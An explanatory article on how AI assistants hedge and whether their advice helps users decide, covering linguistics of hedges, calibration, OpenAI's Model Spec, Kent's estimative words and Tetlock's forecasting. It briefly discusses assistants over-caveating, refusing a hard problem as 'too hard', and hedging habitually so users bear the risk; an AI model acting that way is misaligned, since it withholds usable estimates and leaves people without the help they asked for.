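# Verbal Hedging by AI Assistants and the Usefulness of Their Advice for Decisions

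## What a hedge is and when advice can be acted on

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "might", "I think" or "in some cases". People hedge constantly in conversation. AI assistants, the chat programs that run on large language models, also hedge when users ask about symptoms, contracts, savings or travel. An assistant's hedge can truthfully indicate that the answer is uncertain. It can also replace an estimate the assistant could have given, leaving the user to work out the risk alone. Much of the debate about hedging by assistants is about how often each of these happens and how readers interpret the hedges.

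Suppose a traveller is about to book two flights on separate tickets, with fifty minutes between them. A later second flight would cost €90 more, while missing the connection would mean buying a new ticket for €300. The traveller asks an assistant whether fifty minutes is enough, and the assistant could answer in at least four ways.

"There is about a 40% chance that you miss the second flight, so I would pay for the later one" is a committed estimate, an answer that can turn out wrong. The traveller can compare it with the prices. A 40% chance of losing €300 is an expected loss of €120, which is more than the €90 for the later flight, so the later flight is the better buy. At 10%, the expected loss would be only €30, and the short connection would be better. The two options are equal at 30%, which is this traveller's action threshold, the probability above which acting is the better choice.

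When the assistant says "You will probably make it," it uses a probability word, a hedge that states how likely something is. "Probably" fits both a 60% and a 90% chance of catching the flight. These chances match the 40% and 10% risks in the paragraph above, which call for opposite purchases. The traveller now knows that success is more likely than failure, but still doesn't know which purchase to make.

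The answer "It depends on the time of day, the distance between the gates and whether you have checked luggage" is true, but it leaves out how much each factor matters. A fuller answer would give two committed estimates, "about 60% with a suitcase, about 10% with hand luggage". These also show the traveller that leaving the suitcase at home would help.

A disclaimer is a general notice about the adviser's limits or role, such as "I am an AI and cannot see live flight information. Please check with your airline." It gives no information about how likely a particular answer is to be right, since the same words could follow a question about a twenty-minute connection or a three-hour one. A traveller can act on it only by asking someone else, which helps if the airline has a better answer.

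### Fuzzy claims and weak commitments

The linguist George Lakoff established "hedge" as a term in the study of language with *Hedges* (1973), where he was interested in categories. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had asked people to rank animals by how well they matched the ideal bird. The order was fairly stable, with robins at the top, followed by eagles, chickens and penguins, and bats near the bottom. Lakoff described such rankings with fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. On his rough scale for American men, someone of 5'7" is tall to degree 0.3 and someone of 5'11" to degree 0.8.

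Lakoff defines hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". "Sort of" fits middling members of a category better than the best ones. It is true, or nearly true, that a chicken is sort of a bird, but false that a robin is, because a robin simply is a bird. Other hedges select among the criteria for belonging to a category. Lakoff's example is Richard Nixon, who was "technically" a Quaker but, "strictly speaking", was not, since he met the formal criterion without holding the views that usually go with it. Similarly, if an assistant calls a clause in a lease "technically" enforceable, the tenant may reasonably wonder what the clause lacks beyond meeting the formal criteria.

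Lakoff's list of some sixty expressions includes intensifiers such as "very" and "really" but not "might" or "probably". Linguists only later counted such words, which matter most in advice, as hedges. *Hedging*, a research survey from the European University Viadrina, describes how linguists extended the term from words that blur a category to words that change how firmly a speaker commits to a whole statement.

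Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, found that doctors on a large paediatric intensive-care unit used both kinds of hedge, and that much of the uncertainty there was about the medicine itself. The philosopher Peter van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, cites them as finding one hedge every fifteen seconds. Itani (1995), in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Hedges in English and Japanese*, presents Prince et al.'s four types of hedge using the doctors' own sentences.

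Approximators, which include adaptors and rounders, change what the speaker claims. An adaptor applies a term to a case it doesn't quite fit ("His feet are sort of blue"). A rounder marks a figure as approximate, as when a doctor gave a patient's fluid intake and output as "about ten fifty over five fifty". Shields leave the claim as it is and change the speaker's commitment to it. A speaker uses a plausibility shield to present the claim as a piece of reasoning ("I think we can probably just slow him down") and an attribution shield to attribute it to someone else ("According to Dr. Smith, there was a dramatic response").

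Someone taking advice can treat "The walk takes about fifteen minutes" as a firm claim despite the word "about", because a forty-minute walk would prove it wrong. A speaker who says "I think the walk takes fifteen minutes" can later say they weren't sure.

Viadrina agrees with the linguist John Skelton that the division is "sustainable only in the abstract", and examples from other writers support this. Itani describes a speaker who looks at a grey sky, says it will rain, and adds that according to the forecast it will. Here "according to" strengthens the claim. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, consider the sentence "Jane probably left the party". If the question was who *probably* left, "probably" is part of the answer, and someone could rebut it by showing that Jane's leaving was improbable. If the question was who left, "probably" hedges the answer "Jane", and someone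 could rebut it by showing that only Jack left.

Similarly, "probably" is a vague answer if the traveller asks "How likely am I to make it?", but a hedged answer if the traveller asks "Will I make it?" Viadrina concludes that no clear-cut list of hedging expressions is possible, which makes it hard to count the hedges in a model's output by searching for words.

### Why speakers hedge

Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, studied hedges in research articles. In 56 articles from eight disciplines he counted 14.6 hedges per thousand words, with philosophy at 18.5 and physics at 9.6. He gives three reasons for hedging. One is accuracy, as when a biologist writes that X may cause Y because the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Another is self-protection. "It seems that the ratio gives accurate results" leaves no particular person to blame if the results are wrong.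 The third is politeness, since "we suggest" leaves colleagues room to disagree. Hyland adds that a given hedge often can't be attributed to a single motive.

He also compared articles with university textbooks in three disciplines and found hedges almost three times as common in the articles. This is partly because textbooks mostly present settled knowledge, and partly because their authors don't have to persuade sceptical experts. How much even a careful writer hedges is therefore an imperfect guide to how doubtful the claims are.

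The linguist Bruce Fraser, quoted in Petcova (2025), treats hedging as part of pragmatic competence, the ability to convey a message with all its nuances and, as a hearer, to understand a message as the speaker meant it. Fraser had earlier studied what he called hedged performatives, such as "I must advise you to remain quiet". The speaker does give the advice, but "must" relieves the speaker of some responsibility for giving it. Itani discusses a weaker case, "I might suggest that you ask again", and cannot think of a context in which its speaker isn't hedging. An assistant's "you may want to consult a professional" is similar, because the assistant makes a recommendation without fully committing to it.

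Van Elswyk argues that hedges let a speaker pass on evidence while warning hearers how far to trust it. In his account, a plain statement signals knowledge, so without hedges a speaker who had good evidence but didn't know would have to keep quiet or mislead. He argues that self-protection can't be the purpose of hedges, because a way of speaking survives only if hearers benefit too, and they gain nothing when a speaker guards a reputation.

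Van Elswyk therefore thinks that people who hedge for strategic reasons deprive their hearers of the right to a stronger belief, one the speaker could have supported. He also separates hedges from prefaces such as "Don't hold me to this, but", which speakers use to try to shift the blame and which give the hearer no information about the speaker's evidence. An assistant's disclaimer is similar to these prefaces.

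It is doubtful that this account applies to assistants, because it is based on human speakers who learn from one another and face social consequences for misleading people. An assistant's hedges come from training, and they would have the function van Elswyk describes only if training had favoured that function.

Itani cites the anthropologist Elinor Keenan, who reported that Malagasy speakers in Madagascar customarily avoid explicit commitments. A host who has already fixed the date of a ceremony may answer "around September", because the family would lose face if the day slipped. An English hearer who is told that a friend lives "somewhere in the south of France" concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town, but a Malagasy hearer would not. Vagueness is evidence of ignorance only when the speaker would have been more exact had they known more. If an assistant hedges out of habit, its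 users can't tell from a vague answer whether it knows more, but many will assume, like the English hearer, that it doesn't.

### The hedges in assistants' answers

Linguists' vocabulary for hedging fits machine-written hedges fairly well. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reworded correct answers to factual questions at four levels of confidence, from lowest to high. Of the English expressions, 67.5% contained at least one term from a list of hedges that Hyland drew up in 1998, mostly everyday words of possibility and evidence. Some of the rest would be expected to lack one, since a highly confident answer needs no hedge.

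The table sorts the kinds of wording a user is likely to meet, with the traveller's question as the running case.

| Type | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptor | "The two terminals are more or less one building." | Stretches a description to a case it only partly fits |
| Rounder | "The walk takes about 15 minutes." | Gives an approximate figure in place of an exact one |
| Plausibility shield | "You will probably make it." | Keeps the claim and weakens the commitment |
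| Attribution shield | "According to the airport, 45 minutes is enough." | Moves responsibility to a source |
| Hedged recommendation | "You might want to consider the later flight." | Half gives the advice |
| Open condition | "It depends on whether you have checked luggage." | Names a factor and makes no claim about the outcome |
| Disclaimer | "I am an AI and cannot see live flight data." | Describes the adviser and leaves this connection out |

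The adaptor, the rounder and the shields come directly from Prince and colleagues, and the hedged recommendation comes from Fraser. This literature has no settled category for the open condition. Benton and van Elswyk count "if I'm not mistaken" as a hedge, but that phrase concerns the speaker's reliability, while "It depends on your luggage" concerns the world. A very good answer can start with "It depends on your luggage", but an answer that says nothing more can be a poor one.

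### Calibration, discrimination and useful advice

A language model is first trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Developers then show it examples of good answers to requests, a step called instruction tuning. They also collect preference judgements, in which people (or another AI model) compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores new answers by how well the judges would probably have liked them. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The result is an aligned assistant, a language model further trained to be helpful, honest and safe. Because the reward model scores the wording of an answer along with its content, phrases that please the judges become more common, whether they are cautious or confident. Terranova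 and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that reward models tend to favour high confidence. The procedure ties the strength of a hedge to the chance that the claim is right only if the judges or the developers check for that.

An adviser's expressed confidence can be measured for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often claims made with that confidence are true. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that answers with a confidence of 0.45 should be correct 45 times in 100 on average. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p. Discrimination is how well expressed confidence separates right answers from wrong ones or, in a forecast, cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't.

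An adviser can have either property without the other. Suppose three advisers each forecast the chance of a missed flight on ten trips with tight connections, and five of those trips end in a missed flight. The prices are the same as before, so the traveller buys the later flight whenever the forecast is above 30%.

| Adviser | Forecasts of a missed flight | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost over ten trips |
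|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% for every trip | 0 | 0.50 | €900 |
| Ben | 80% for five trips (four missed), 20% for the other five (one missed) | 0 | 0.80 | €750 |
| Cleo | 60% where Ben gives 80%, 40% where Ben gives 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | €900 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the forecast and what happened. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly drawn missed trip had a higher forecast than a randomly drawn caught trip, counting a tie as half. Of the 25 possible pairs, Ben gets 16 right and ties on 8, so he scores 20 out of 25, or 0.80. Ada ties on every pair and scores 0.50, the same as tossing a coin.

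Ada is perfectly calibrated, since she gave 50% ten times and the traveller would have missed five of those flights. But her forecasts are nearly useless because they don't separate the risky trips from the safe ones, so the traveller pays the extra €90 all ten times. Someone who already knew that half of such connections fail would have done the same without her, and someone who didn't would learn it from her first forecast and nothing more from the other nine.

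Ben's traveller spends €450 on five later flights and €300 on one missed connection, a total of €750. Cleo sorts the trips exactly as Ben does, but she moves every probability closer to 50%. Her 40% and her 60% are both above the traveller's threshold, so the traveller buys the later flight every time and gets no benefit from how well she sorts the trips. The traveller could benefit by noticing, over many trips, that Cleo's 40% means 20%, but few people keep that sort of record on an adviser.

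Training can move these two properties in opposite directions. Terranova and colleagues tested models with and without instruction tuning on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. When they measured confidence by the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options, or by how often it repeated an answer, the tuned models had better discrimination and worse calibration. When they measured it by the words or numbers in the answer itself, tuning improved calibration. So calling a model "well calibrated" means little unless the reader knows which signal the researchers measured, and users normally see only the text of the answer.

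Neither property guarantees that advice is worth having, because that also depends on who is asking. An answer is decision-useful when it could change what this user does for the better. Our traveller would buy the same ticket whether Cleo said 40% or 60%, so distinguishing between the two doesn't help here. If the later flight cost another traveller €150 extra, the two options would be equally good at 50%, so the same two forecasts would lead to different choices. A confident figure that is badly wrong can also change the choice and leave the traveller worse off, so commitment alone doesn't make an answer decision-useful.

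Some hedged answers are decision-useful. "It depends on your luggage" helps a person who hadn't thought about the suitcase and can travel without it, but it doesn't help someone who has to bring the suitcase and wants to know whether to spend the €90.

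## The view that hedging protects the user

The argument for hedging is that it warns users an answer may be wrong and gives them a reason to check it before acting. A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so without a hedge, the text often gives users no sign of a mistake.

Suppose a student asks whether she needs a transit visa to change planes abroad, and the assistant is 90% sure that she doesn't. If it is wrong, the airline will turn her away and she will lose a €400 ticket. Checking the rule on the embassy's website would take ten minutes of her time, which she values at €5. If the assistant says "You don't need a visa" and she trusts it, her expected loss is €40. "I don't think you need one, but look at the embassy's site" costs her only €5 if she looks. The hedge remains the better answer until the assistant is 98.75% sure, when the expected loss from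 trusting it also falls to €5.

The exact wording of the hedge hardly matters for the student, who should check at almost any level of confidence. "Probably", "I think" and "about 90%" all lead her to do so. "Probably" was too vague for the traveller with the tight connection because it could cover risks both above and below the threshold for acting. Vague hedges are most useful where mistakes can do serious harm and checking is easy, as with many questions about medicines or official deadlines.

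The hedge helps the student only if it leads her to check. It adds nothing if she would have checked anyway, and she runs the same €40 risk as before if she ignores it because she has seen the same phrase next to a hundred correct answers. Only experiments can show which of these cases is common.

Defenders of hedging also point out that many questions have no single answer until the user supplies a fact or a preference. An assistant that answers such a question without qualification is guessing that fact or preference, and may guess wrong.

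### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

OpenAI covers both arguments in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The Model Spec is only OpenAI's policy, and other developers have their own. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a separate rulebook that Microsoft published in September 2026, and *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* (Chan) cites the constitution that guides the model Claude as another example.

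As a rule of thumb, OpenAI (2025, version of 27 October) tells the assistant to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". Hedging matters more when the assistant is less sure and when a wrong answer would do more harm. The student's €40 was calculated from the same two quantities, by multiplying a 10% chance of error by the €400 ticket. The words "or should" extend the rule to users who would ignore a risk they ought to consider. To follow the rule, the assistant needs some idea of what the user stands to lose.

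OpenAI then ranks five outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It adds that the assistant should respond to this ranking by using reasoning and tools to become more certain, not by avoiding expressions of uncertainty. If asked for the population of Paraguay, for example, it should search the web rather than rely on an old census figure.

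OpenAI gives a pair of examples about MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears widely on the web, so the assistant should give it, and OpenAI counts adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. The assistant has not memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should recommend a tool that computes hashes. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even after "I believe", and a worse one without those words.

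Another example fits the ranking less well. On a hard competition math problem, offering a flawed solution and naming the doubtful assumption is only a minor fault. Saying just "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, even though giving no answer ranks above giving a hedged wrong one. OpenAI evidently also cares whether the assistant tried to solve the problem.

OpenAI objects to excessive qualification elsewhere. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The assistant should give the reported reasons, mark its own guesses with "might" and add that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects both a reply that states the explanation as fact and one that says the reason is hard to know and "all just speculation at this point". According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 after feedback from users, partly to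 reduce unnecessary caveats.

OpenAI wants its assistant to express uncertainty in conversational language by default, and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them. The assistant can say "I think" or "It might be" when its leading guess has a decent chance of being wrong. It can also give ranges for uncertain quantities, such as 100 to 150 extinct species.

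Under this default, an assistant would tell the traveller with the tight connection something like "I think you'll make it", whether the risk of missing the flight was 10% or 40%. The traveller can ask for a number, but first has to realise that one would help. The default fits poorly with the rule of thumb, because those two risks call for different tickets. It might still be a good default if most people understand words better than figures, which experiments could test.

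The Model Spec's clause on uncertainty is a guideline, its weakest kind of default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that context can override a guideline, while only an explicit instruction can override a stronger default such as truthfulness. A user's casual tone might therefore lead the assistant to hedge less, but it doesn't permit the assistant to mislead. OpenAI considers it lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. That rule can require a hedge, but it can also count against one if the assistant has a usable estimate and deliberately says only "It depends".

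OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since October 2025. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the text around five values, including honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the new version includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and that OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed style guidance. This may affect the preference for conversational wording, so that preference is best dated to 2025. The blogger Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

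OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target, and its models miss it fairly often. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six of its models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, 87%.

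The top-scoring model was also the grader, which is a reason for some caution. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such cases come up. The test averaged fewer than three conversations per clause, so it provides little evidence about hedging in particular. OpenAI also lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often require different training techniques, so a model could do well overall and still hedge badly.

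### When the ranking favours a hedge

OpenAI's ranking gives the order of the five outcomes but not the distances between them, and the distances decide when a hedge is worthwhile. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.6, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.4 and a confident wrong answer −1. These scores are only illustrative. If the assistant's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

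- Plain answer: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1
- Hedged answer: 0.6*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.4
- No answer: 0

The plain answer beats the hedged one when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *p* − 0.4, which happens when *p* is above 60%. The hedged answer beats silence when *p* is above 40%. So the assistant should answer plainly above 60% confidence, hedge between 40% and 60%, and stay silent below 40%.

Other scores that keep the same order give very different limits. In each row of the table, a confident right answer still scores 1 and no answer scores 0.

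| Case | Hedged right | Hedged wrong | Confident wrong | Stay silent | Hedge | Answer plainly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1 | Below 40% | 40–60% | Above 60% |
| Costlier mistakes | 0.6 | −0.4 | −3 | Below 40% | 40–87% | Above 87% |
| Readers use the hedge well | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1 | Below 10% | 10–90% | Above 90% |
| Readers use the hedge badly | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1 | Below 50% | Never | Above 50% |

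An assistant could follow the ranking perfectly whether it hedged most of its answers or none of them. The ranking does rule out some scoring schemes, such as a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. That test rewards guessing at any confidence above zero, whereas OpenAI ranks a missing answer above a wrong one.

Hedging is best at some level of confidence only if it leaves a smaller share of the harm from a wrong answer than of the benefit from a right one. If a hedged right answer scores *a*, a hedged wrong answer −*b* and a confident wrong answer −*c*, then *b*/*c* must be smaller than *a*. In the first row of the table, 40% of the harm and 60% of the benefit remain, so hedging is sometimes best. In the last row, 60% of the harm and 40% of the benefit remain, so hedging is never best.

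If users ignore half of all hedged answers at random, they avoid half the harm from the wrong ones and lose half the benefit of the right ones. Either answering plainly or saying nothing would then always serve them at least as well as hedging. Users who check hedged answers do better, because most of the answers they reject are wrong. Hedges can also help when users have different stakes, since someone with a lot to lose can ignore a doubtful answer while someone with little to lose acts on it. Hedging therefore protects users only if it leads them to check answers or consider their stakes, and making them generally more wary of the assistant isn't enough.

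### Questions with no single answer

"Yes" is the right answer to "Should I take the short connection?" for travellers with hand luggage, but not for those with a suitcase to check. The scoring example leaves out this dependence on the user because it assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. Defenders of hedging conclude that when the assistant doesn't know about the luggage, the honest answer is conditional, and a firm one would only hide a guess about the user.

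OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Under its guideline on missing information, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume the city in New York, list its colleges and invite a correction. Asking which Rochester the user means would violate the guideline. But if a user asks for the roster of the Giants, a name shared by teams in three leagues, the assistant should ask which team, unless it already knows which one the user supports. In most cases, OpenAI wants the assistant to attempt an answer and say what further information would improve it.

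The same approach works for advice. The assistant could tell the traveller, "I'm assuming you have a suitcase to check, so I'd buy the later flight. With only hand luggage, I'd keep the short connection." Both recommendations fit the earlier estimates of a 60% risk with a suitcase and 10% without. This answer is as conditional as "It depends on your luggage", but both kinds of traveller would know from it what to buy.

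An assistant can often deal with missing preferences in a similar way. A traveller on the way to a wedding may think arriving late is much worse than paying for a new ticket. The assistant can't know how much worse, but it can work out where the advice changes. With hand luggage and a 10% risk of missing the connection, the later flight is worth €90 if a missed connection would do more than €900 of harm in total. The assistant can do this arithmetic and leave the value judgement to the traveller by saying, "The short connection is the better choice unless avoiding a missed connection is worth more than about €900 to you, including the price of a new ticket."

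This reply to the argument has limits. Three unknown yes-or-no facts produce eight cases, and a short question about the most important fact may help more than a long list of conditions. Acting on a wrong assumption can also be hard to undo. OpenAI gives the example of a text message meant for a user's spouse that goes to an ex, and stating the assumption helps little if the user reads it after the message is sent. Some people also ask for advice because they are still working out what they want, and a recommendation based on assumed preferences may push them towards somebody else's.

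Sometimes the assistant also has no good basis for an estimate. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI approves a reply that says forgiveness is too personal to predict and offers to discuss how people rebuild trust, and rejects one that assures the user she will. Declining to predict seems reasonable here, since the assistant has no information about her. It would be harder to defend for the tight connection, where the departure times and the airport are good evidence of the risk.

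OpenAI also says that when a user asks for an opinion, the assistant should present it as subjective rather than uncertain. A traveller who reads "I'd pay for the later flight, but I'm putting a lot of weight on arriving on time" can see what to disagree with, whereas "I'm not sure which is better" suggests that there is a fact still to find. The assistant should be more reserved on politics. When a user asks which of two presidents it prefers, the approved reply is that it tries not to pick sides.

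That neutrality doesn't extend to settled facts. When a user insists that the Earth is flat, the assistant should say that this contradicts the scientific consensus, though it needn't keep arguing. The missing-preferences argument doesn't justify treating the question as open, because the Earth's shape doesn't depend on anything about the user.

An assistant also has less reason to say "It depends on your priorities" and leave a recommendation open when the user has already told it what those priorities are. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who wants to quit a job the next day asks for a resignation letter. The assistant recalls that the user is saving for a home and wants a stable income, and it points out the conflict before drafting anything. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 version has a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to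 understand people's intentions and preferences.

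## The view that vague hedging passes the risk to the user

A vague warning was good enough for the student with the visa question, because she could look up the rule in ten minutes. Many people who ask for advice cannot check it and must choose based on what the adviser told them. Critics of vague hedging worry mainly about these people. They argue that an adviser who has a rough idea of the odds and says only "there is some risk" withholds what the user needs to choose. Intelligence analysts debated this long before AI assistants existed.

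### Kent's table of odds

Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), described how he came to worry about vague language at the CIA. He sat on the board that prepared National Intelligence Estimates, reports on foreign affairs for senior US officials. In March 1951 one of these reports concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, all of whom had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

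The disagreement within the board alarmed Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. About twenty experts had worked on the draft, the twenty-ninth estimate in the series. He wondered whether the board had spent five months approving judgements that its members only seemed to agree on.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to match phrases with odds. They started with eleven phrases, decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions, and cut the list to five.

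| Phrase | Central estimate | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent reserved "possible" for events that analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on, and he didn't want anyone to modify it with words like "serious" or "distinct". He wrote that it is possible for any of ten horses in a race to win, even one with three legs. But the fact that a three-legged horse could win is no reason to leave out the odds against it.

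Even this table wouldn't have helped the traveller with the tight connection, because "You will probably not miss it" would mean a risk between 20% and 40%, a range that includes the traveller's action threshold of 30%. Kent also saw that if something important has a 30% chance of being true, a reader who sees "unlikely" will probably take a more negative view than the writer intended. He advised using a few more words in such cases.

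Kent called colleagues who resisted his table "poets" and those on his side "mathematicians". The poets thought that a writer on human affairs could convey only a general sense of the odds, and wanted to keep using phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible". Kent objected that writers used these phrases to hint at odds they would not dare to state. One poet replied that Kent was giving language a "bogus precision". Kent admitted that the poets had one very good point, that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful writer's exact meaning. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by his colleague David Wark, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

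Kent also thought that analysts hedged to protect themselves. When an estimate was difficult but possible, they used an expression that seemed definite but that, he wrote, "absolves us completely of the responsibility". His examples include "it appears", "suggests" and "reportedly", which leave it unclear who is making the judgement and how good the evidence is.

Kent was more forgiving of conditional answers. When a reader demanded an estimate that nobody could make, analysts sometimes listed the "ifs" and left the reader to watch how they turned out, which Kent described as an attempt to stay honest. By the same standard, "It depends on your luggage" is a fair answer only if the assistant can't estimate the risk either with a suitcase or without one.

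The CIA never adopted the table. In a later note to Kent's essay, the agency wrote that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail", though it called the essay a classic. But in 2015 the US Director of National Intelligence issued a scale of seven categories, each with a numerical range.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* how President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1961 to evaluate the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, General David Gray, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Gray later believed that his wording had made the blunder possible, though nobody can know whether Kennedy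 would have cancelled the invasion if he had read "30%".

### Forecasts that nobody can score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock adds that vague forecasts prevent forecasters from improving. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on the context. A forecaster who says it can hardly be wrong. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can still argue that it almost did or eventually will.

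In the lecture *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock said that well-known pundits have learned to sound bold without committing themselves. They describe a vivid scenario but give no probability, conditions or date. He considers this a rational way to keep an audience in a world full of surprises. In *The Power of Precise Predictions*, Tetlock and Scoblic argue that this vagueness harms everyone else. Forecasters who can't be proved wrong feel less accountable, which encourages them to be overconfident, and nobody can find out which ways of thinking produce good forecasts.

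Even a numerical forecast is hard to judge from a single outcome. In The Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a prediction market that gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down the Obamacare health-care law. The court upheld the law, and a New York Times journalist called the forecast wrong. But the market had also given a 25% chance that the law would survive. Only a record of many forecasts can show whether a forecaster's "75%" is too high or too low.

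A common way to score such a record is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecast that something "might happen" can't be scored this way because it doesn't include a number.

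Between 2011 and 2015 Tetlock and his colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to receive training in probabilistic reasoning. According to Tetlock, the training took about an hour and improved people's probability judgements by about 10% over the following year. The researchers could measure that improvement only because the volunteers stated their forecasts as numerical probabilities.

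Forecasters can also misuse numbers to look good. In a discussion with Tetlock, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that an analyst who says "100%" and is right becomes the person everyone consults, while one who says "95%" does not. The Brier score, where lower is better, discourages this exaggeration only slightly. If the analyst believes the chance is 95%, saying so gives an expected score of 0.0475, and saying 100% gives 0.05. Some other scoring rules penalize a wrong "100%" so heavily that the forecaster can never recover.

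Tetlock's argument fits AI assistants better than it fits pundits in one respect. A single model answers many similar questions, so its developer could quickly collect a long record. If the assistant gave travellers estimates of their chance of missing a flight, the developer could learn much more from thousands of outcomes than one user could from a single missed flight. The developer couldn't score the assistant's answers if it told every traveller "you might miss it".

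### What pooling costs

Kent's and Tetlock's points fit into an argument with four steps:

1. The adviser has information about how likely a bad outcome is.
2. A vague word gives the user only part of that information.
3. The user has to choose anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice.
4. Whatever happens, the adviser can claim to have been right.

The argument doesn't assume a bad motive, because an assistant that hedges out of habit leaves the user as uninformed as an analyst who hedges to avoid blame. How much the user loses depends on what is at stake in the decision.

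Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether an ageing boiler is likely to break down this winter. Replacing a worn part now would cost $300 and prevent a breakdown that would cost $1,000. As with the traveller's flights, the action threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents, which here is 30%. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the same rule to users of weather forecasts.

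Half of the boilers people ask about have a 10% risk of breaking down, and the other half have a 50% risk. The assistant could use the owners' descriptions to tell the two groups apart, but it says both have "some risk".

- If all the owners replace the part, each pays $300.
- If none of them do, half have an expected loss of $100 and half an expected loss of $500, for an average of $300.
- If the assistant gives each owner the right figure, the owners at 10% wait, with an expected loss of $100, and the owners at 50% pay $300. The average is $200.

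Pooling means using one phrase for cases with different probabilities, so the reader can't tell them apart. Here it costs $100 per decision.

The owners in this example understand the advice correctly. They could all know that "some risk" means 30% on average and would still pay $300. An agreed vocabulary like Kent's would have prevented the confusion over Yugoslavia, but it can't supply a distinction that the adviser never made. An assistant can also pool with a number or a flat statement, by telling every owner "30%" or "Your boiler will be fine."

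The cost of pooling changes with the price of the part. In each row below, the owners who hear "some risk" choose whatever is cheaper on average.

| Price of the part | Action threshold | Average cost with "some risk" | Average cost with "10%" or "50%" | Cost of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5% | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| $200 | 20% | $200 | $150 | $50 |
| $300 | 30% | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| $400 | 40% | $300 | $250 | $50 |
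| $600 | 60% | $300 | $300 | $0 |

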